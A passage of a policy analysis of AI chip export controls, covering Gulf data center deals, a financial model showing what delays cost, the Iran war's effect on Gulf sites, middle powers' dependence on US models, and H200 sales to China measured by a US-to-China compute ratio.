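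The rule also gives fewer officials a say. The commerce secretary decides on new companies within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule leaves out the Defense and Energy Departments, which help review ordinary licenses. In Reuters' *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce Department official said the new rules left no room for debate within the administration.

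The department explained what the United States gains by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its export controls, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It did not mention any limit on Emirati investment in Chinese AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and cited reported concerns about diversion to China.

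### What a year's delay costs

The Gulf deals raise a broader question about where companies should build AI data centers. *The Compute Coalition*, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center with GB200 chips in each of ten countries to find out what makes a country attractive to these companies.

The model adds up revenue over 12 years, subtracts the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes, and adds the business's estimated value at the end. It discounts future money by about 6 percent a year, so a dollar that arrives next year counts as about 94 cents. In this model, the American data center is worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value various changes would remove.

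| Change to the US data center | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Electricity matters less than many governments assume because it costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the paper's baseline. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost, and their price is similar everywhere, so cheap land or labor saves a company relatively little. The paper concludes that governments should shorten the wait for permits and grid connections rather than offer subsidies.

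The cost of delay comes mostly from the discount rate. At 6 percent, getting $10 billion one year late costs about $570 million in today's money, close to the model's result. An investor who discounts the future more heavily would put the cost higher. The model also values computing time at rental prices, so it leaves out another advantage described in the paper: an AI developer that gets its chips sooner can build better models, win more customers and use those models in its own research.

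Speed explains much of the ranking of countries. The paper estimates that a major project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranked first overall, with a data center there valued at 3.5 percent more than one in the United States.

These timelines involve a good deal of judgment. For the United States, recent projects averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with a grid connection. The paper raises these estimates to 18 and 30 months because the sample may favor fast projects and waits for grid connections are growing. The five-month adjustment is sensible, but it is larger than the two-month gap between the United States and the UAE. For most other countries, the paper has fewer examples and reports moderate to low confidence.

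Demand could also change the ranking. The authors assumed that a data center earns the same revenue in every country. Cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips fell within a 10 percent band in most countries, but were 23 percent higher in South Korea. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a data center's value, so price differences within that band could outweigh the UAE's entire advantage. The authors called their conclusions tentative because they worked mainly from public data, and companies keep much of the relevant information private. The finding that long delays are expensive is much more robust than the order of the leading countries.

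### The war and Gulf data centers

The baseline leaves out the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. In March, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Its military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. The fighting disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which builders use to import materials, and made it harder to attract engineers.

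Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two scenarios. In the milder one, the war delays a project by six months, raises construction costs (apart from computing equipment) by 10 percent, and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of capital spending. The Emirati data center is then worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. In the other, a long war delays the project by a year, raises those costs by 20 percent, and adds a 1 percent premium. The UAE then falls to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

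The long scenario may still underestimate the cost of insurance. The authors cited an estimate that the price of Gulf war coverage had risen to 5 percent of the amount insured. An operator that insured its whole investment at that rate would pay five times the premium in the model. But prices right after an attack may not last, and an operator might insure only part of the site.

The companies say they are going ahead. Ruth Berry of Nvidia said in October 2026 that its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), though Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that month that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should operate in 2026. A Stargate site in Texas was running about 100,000 GB200s on slightly more power than that in December 2025,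 so the first phase could hold roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. The full one-gigawatt cluster could hold about 1.25 million.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

The model favors fast construction and, on its baseline numbers, the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still wanted most AI data centers to be in democracies. They proposed a loose network in which the United States and its allies would speed up one another's investments, secure supplies of critical minerals and research AI safety together. Export rules could favor members, somewhat as the AI Diffusion framework did, but Washington would negotiate the terms with its allies.

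Part of the paper's case is practical. The Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in total in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. A 5-gigawatt campus running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, which the Gulf can probably supply. But it would struggle to meet worldwide demand, which the paper projects will reach hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Gulf data centers are also too far from Asian customers for services that need instant responses, and they cannot satisfy laws that require data to stay in another country.

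The paper also raised the concern that countries hosting AI data centers could gain leverage like that of the oil producers in OPEC. It suggested that a government could do real harm with even a single-digit share of world supply if it could credibly shut that share off. Epoch AI, a research firm, expects AI data centers to use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could approach 5 percent of that.

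Their most ambitious claim is that AI will be safer if democracies lead. Authoritarian governments suppress dissent and hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl. A comfortable democratic lead would also ease the pressure to race, which worries supporters of control too.

The financial model compares returns, so it does not test any of this. It would give the same results if authoritarian governments had better safety records. The Chernobyl argument also mainly concerns who develops and supervises a system, which need not depend on where the chips are. OpenAI could train a model in Abu Dhabi under the same internal rules it follows in Texas. Location still affects the risk of theft and seizure and the host's power to make demands, so the coalition has a stronger case on security than on accidents.

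The remedy is also somewhat at odds with the goal. The paper's stated aim was to shift the balance toward democracies without speeding up the whole buildout. But faster permits and grid connections in a dozen democracies would probably add to the total, and China and the Gulf might respond by building faster. Whether the world would then have more time for safety depends on how large the democratic lead became, which the paper did not estimate.

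### What middle powers can do

The coalition also requires allies to trust Washington. In June 2026, the month the paper appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced model, Mythos, and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), an October article by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, opens with the episode. Hosting a data center would have given an ally little protection, since it would still have depended on an American company for the model and its updates.

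Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) had described this weakness in February, in *The AI Divide*. They pointed out that countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom cannot stockpile AI as they can oil or weapons, because each use of a leading model depends on a foreign company's servers. Such a country could ally closely with the United States or China, but it would have nowhere to turn if its ally cut it off. It could play one against the other, but it might lose access if the world splits into blocs. It could also try to build leading models itself, but an underfunded national effort may never reach the frontier.

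According to the October article, the choice depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington will have the means and the motive to restrict access. Middle powers will then need something that the United States cannot easily do without. The Dutch company ASML is the clearest example, because every manufacturer of advanced chips needs its machines. This kind of leverage is valuable in almost every scenario in the article, but few countries have a company like ASML, and creating one could take decades.

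Others would rely less on Washington. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can act together to preserve a choice between the United States and China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national "sovereign AI" strategies. Within the Carnegie program, Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, urged middle powers to compete at using AI in their governments and economies. But Leicht has also called for allied democracies to build their own leading models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him.

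That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the biggest American technology companies expect to spend on computing clusters in 2026. A group of rich countries could afford it, but they would have to agree on who pays, who hosts the data centers and who controls the models. The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers can easily escape their dependence on the great powers. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), he warned that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on them and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

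## Selling AI chips to China: how many and how powerful

The United States built its chip controls to keep the best hardware from China. In December 2025, President Trump relaxed them, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take a quarter of the revenue.

The H200 came out in March 2024. It calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so it counts as about one H100-equivalent. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips outperform it, but *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) pointed out that most of the world's largest AI clusters still depended on H200s and H100s. Phillips-Robins put the H200 about 30 percent ahead of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027.

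### The January rule

The Commerce Department turned the decision into a rule on January 13, 2026. The department reviews each export application separately and caps sales of each chip to China at half the number sold in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the other conditions. Exporters must certify that no military-linked or blacklisted organization will use the chips and that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they go to China.

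The testing probably helps the government collect its money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so the chips have to be imported into the United States for testing, and a presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on those imports.

CNAS considered the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. A chip can change hands once it is inside China, and the rule relies on companies such as Alibaba to report on their own customers, although Chinese law requires these companies to assist the military and security services. Exporters would also struggle to show that their sales don't reduce the supply for American buyers, because the H200 uses the same scarce TSMC capacity as Blackwell. The administration can also approve sales above its own cap.

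### The arguments over the sale

The administration applies the promotion camp's argument about lost markets to China. It argues that Nvidia's sales there would deny Huawei revenue and customer feedback, and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In its view, the United States keeps its lead because it sells only older products, reportedly chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art," according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), an article by Phillips-Robins and Tan. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

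Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the decision "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy." Rush Doshi, who worked on China at the National Security Council, argued that China is already strong in engineering and electricity generation, so exporting American hardware was "possibly decisive in the AI race." Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said "This decision is nuts" and that the United States was "literally handing away our advantage." Sullivan was defending his own policy, since in 2022 he had committed the United States to keeping as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

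The effect of selling Nvidia chips to China depends largely on whether they replace Huawei's chips or add to them. Phillips-Robins noted that Beijing had already signaled it would make companies keep buying from Huawei and use foreign chips only to fill the gaps. If it does, Huawei keeps its revenue and China gets more compute. Chinese developers consistently say that a shortage of chips is their main constraint, which supports opponents of the sales.

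### Quantity before quality

Phillips-Robins still thought the opponents were alarmed too early. He argued that the number of chips sold mattered far more than which chip it was, and the administration had apparently not yet decided on a number. Developers need large stocks of chips to train models, serve customers and run experiments. (In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research.) He cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million H200s in a year if Washington set no limit. That would cut the American advantage in installed compute from more than 10 to 1 to between 5 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. A couple of hundred thousand chips would help the companies that bought them but leave the United States far ahead. Many of those chips would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad.

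Licenses let the Commerce Department release chips slowly. It can set the number of chips and an expiry date for each license, and can revoke a license at any time. Phillips-Robins suggested using licenses as leverage over Beijing, holding back each approval until it made progress on something Washington wanted, such as rare earth shipments. He expected the administration to move slowly anyway, as it had in the Gulf. But he was baffled that Trump had apparently received nothing for the initial announcement. Six weeks earlier, Trump had won a trade truce from President Xi Jinping without offering chips.

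### A target for the compute ratio

In April 2026 Phillips-Robins and Tan took the administration's commitment to exports as given and proposed two limits to reduce the damage. Washington would allow sales only of chips no better than the best that China makes in commercial quantities, so that American progress in chip design would not automatically raise the quality of what China could buy. It would also cap the number of chips sold, in order to protect the compute ratio, or total US AI compute divided by total Chinese AI compute. They thought the ratio was probably between 9 and 12 to 1 and suggested holding it at around 8 or 9 to 1.

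Applied strictly, the first half of the formula would have excluded the H200 until Huawei caught up. This table applies the second half to illustrative stocks of 10 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1 million in China.

| H200s sold to China | Chinese stock afterward | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 10 to 1 |
| 200,000 | 1.2 million | 8.3 to 1 |
| 1 million | 2 million | 5 to 1 |
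| 2 million | 3 million | 3.3 to 1 |

With these stocks, a floor of 9 to 1 allows about 111,000 sales and a floor of 8 to 1 allows 250,000. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants a floor of 10 to 1, which would allow none. Under his plan, sales would stop whenever the ratio fell below the floor and could resume when it recovered.

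But both proposals would allow many more sales as the American stock grew. CNAS estimates that US compute has historically grown about threefold a year. If the American stock grew from 10 million to 30 million, an 8 to 1 limit would let China hold 3.75 million. China would already have its original 1 million, and CNAS expected Chinese factories to make 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, so China could import nearly 2.4 million. Even Moolenaar's floor would allow about 1.6 million.

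A national ratio also doesn't show how each country distributes its chips. CNAS calculated that about 890,000 H200s would nearly equal all the compute that OpenAI had in October 2025. If most of them went to one Chinese developer, that developer could rival a leading American company while the United States as a whole stayed far ahead.

### Measuring the ratio

To apply a ratio, officials need to know how much compute China has. Phillips-Robins and Tan listed the unknowns: chips already installed, factory output, legal imports, smuggling, and how long chips last. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output alone ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

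That gap outweighs the choice between targets, since Moolenaar's target and the Carnegie target differ by a point or two. A 910C has roughly three quarters of an H200's processing power, so 600,000 more of them would add about 450,000 H100-equivalents. If China's illustrative 1 million rested on the low estimate, the high one would raise it to about 1.45 million, and the ratio would be 6.9 to 1 before any Nvidia sales.

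Rented chips are a further problem that the article's list omits. A count of chips inside China would miss those rented in data centers abroad. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China, and some of that training may have happened abroad.

Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan objected that these agencies are not set up for commercial intelligence, and that a wrong estimate would apply to a whole year's orders. They wanted officials to draw on industry sources too, and to decide in advance whether selling too much or too little would be the worse mistake. If selling too much is worse, the target should be conservative. One good reason for a conservative target is that a chip sold by mistake works for years, whereas Nvidia may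 be able to make a delayed sale later. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the rules tightened in 2023.

Even the January cap, which depends on American sales, is hard to quantify. CNAS estimated that it allows about 890,000 H200-equivalents if the department licenses only the two chips subject to the tariff, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, and 2.3 million if it licenses every chip that the rule newly permits. AI Frontiers gave an upper figure of 2 million. In the example above, that range would put the ratio between 5.3 to 1 and 3 to 1.

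### Allied controls on chipmaking equipment

Capping the number of chips sold to China would not remove the strain on American alliances. Allies such as Japan and the Netherlands restrict their own sales to China partly because Washington has assured them that their shared security depends on it. Phillips-Robins expected these governments to ask why they should keep giving up trade if the United States was selling China advanced chips. He did not name an ally that had loosened its controls.

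The administration's plan to take Huawei's customers would hurt the company more if Chinese factories also found it harder to buy chipmaking equipment. Moolenaar's committee has recommended banning all sales to China of deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Current restrictions cover only some Chinese companies. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, so a full ban would need the Dutch government's agreement, and Washington has just given it a reason to refuse.

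### How many chips reached China

Phillips-Robins was right to expect delay, but Beijing caused most of it. By May 2026 the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips. If all ten had the full allowance, the total would be 1 million, slightly more than CNAS thought the cap allowed for the H200 and MI325X together.

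In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of those chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Chinese officials were reportedly planning to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries by August, but most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November several companies had about 10,000 each.

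Two people told Reuters that another 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. If that is right, the chips have already left American territory, and revoking a license would not bring them back. In the illustrative example, Beijing could lower the ratio from 10 to about 6 by letting them in. But the stockpile is probably much smaller, unless Nvidia has yet to record most of the sales. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At a rough price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips.

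On November 17, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as chief executive days earlier, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's behavior counts against the argument that sales will keep China dependent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. Chinese companies still want the American hardware, though. The price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in a year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a total list price above $35 billion. The January cap does not cover those cards but a compute ratio would, which is a practical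 reason to measure total compute.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027.

### The bills in Congress

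Congress may settle part of the question first. Three export control bills are due to be added to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them. As of December 5, the bills are not law.

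The Match Act would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Phillips-Robins thought the H200 decision had undermined efforts to persuade allies. The act would use pressure instead, which could add to their resentment.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among several methods, including electronic location checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Tracking would give officials a better estimate of smuggling, but not of how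 many chips Huawei makes.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but the Commerce Department could still license less powerful H200s case by case. The administration and Beijing would still largely decide how many chips are sold, which Phillips-Robins considered a more important decision than how powerful they are.
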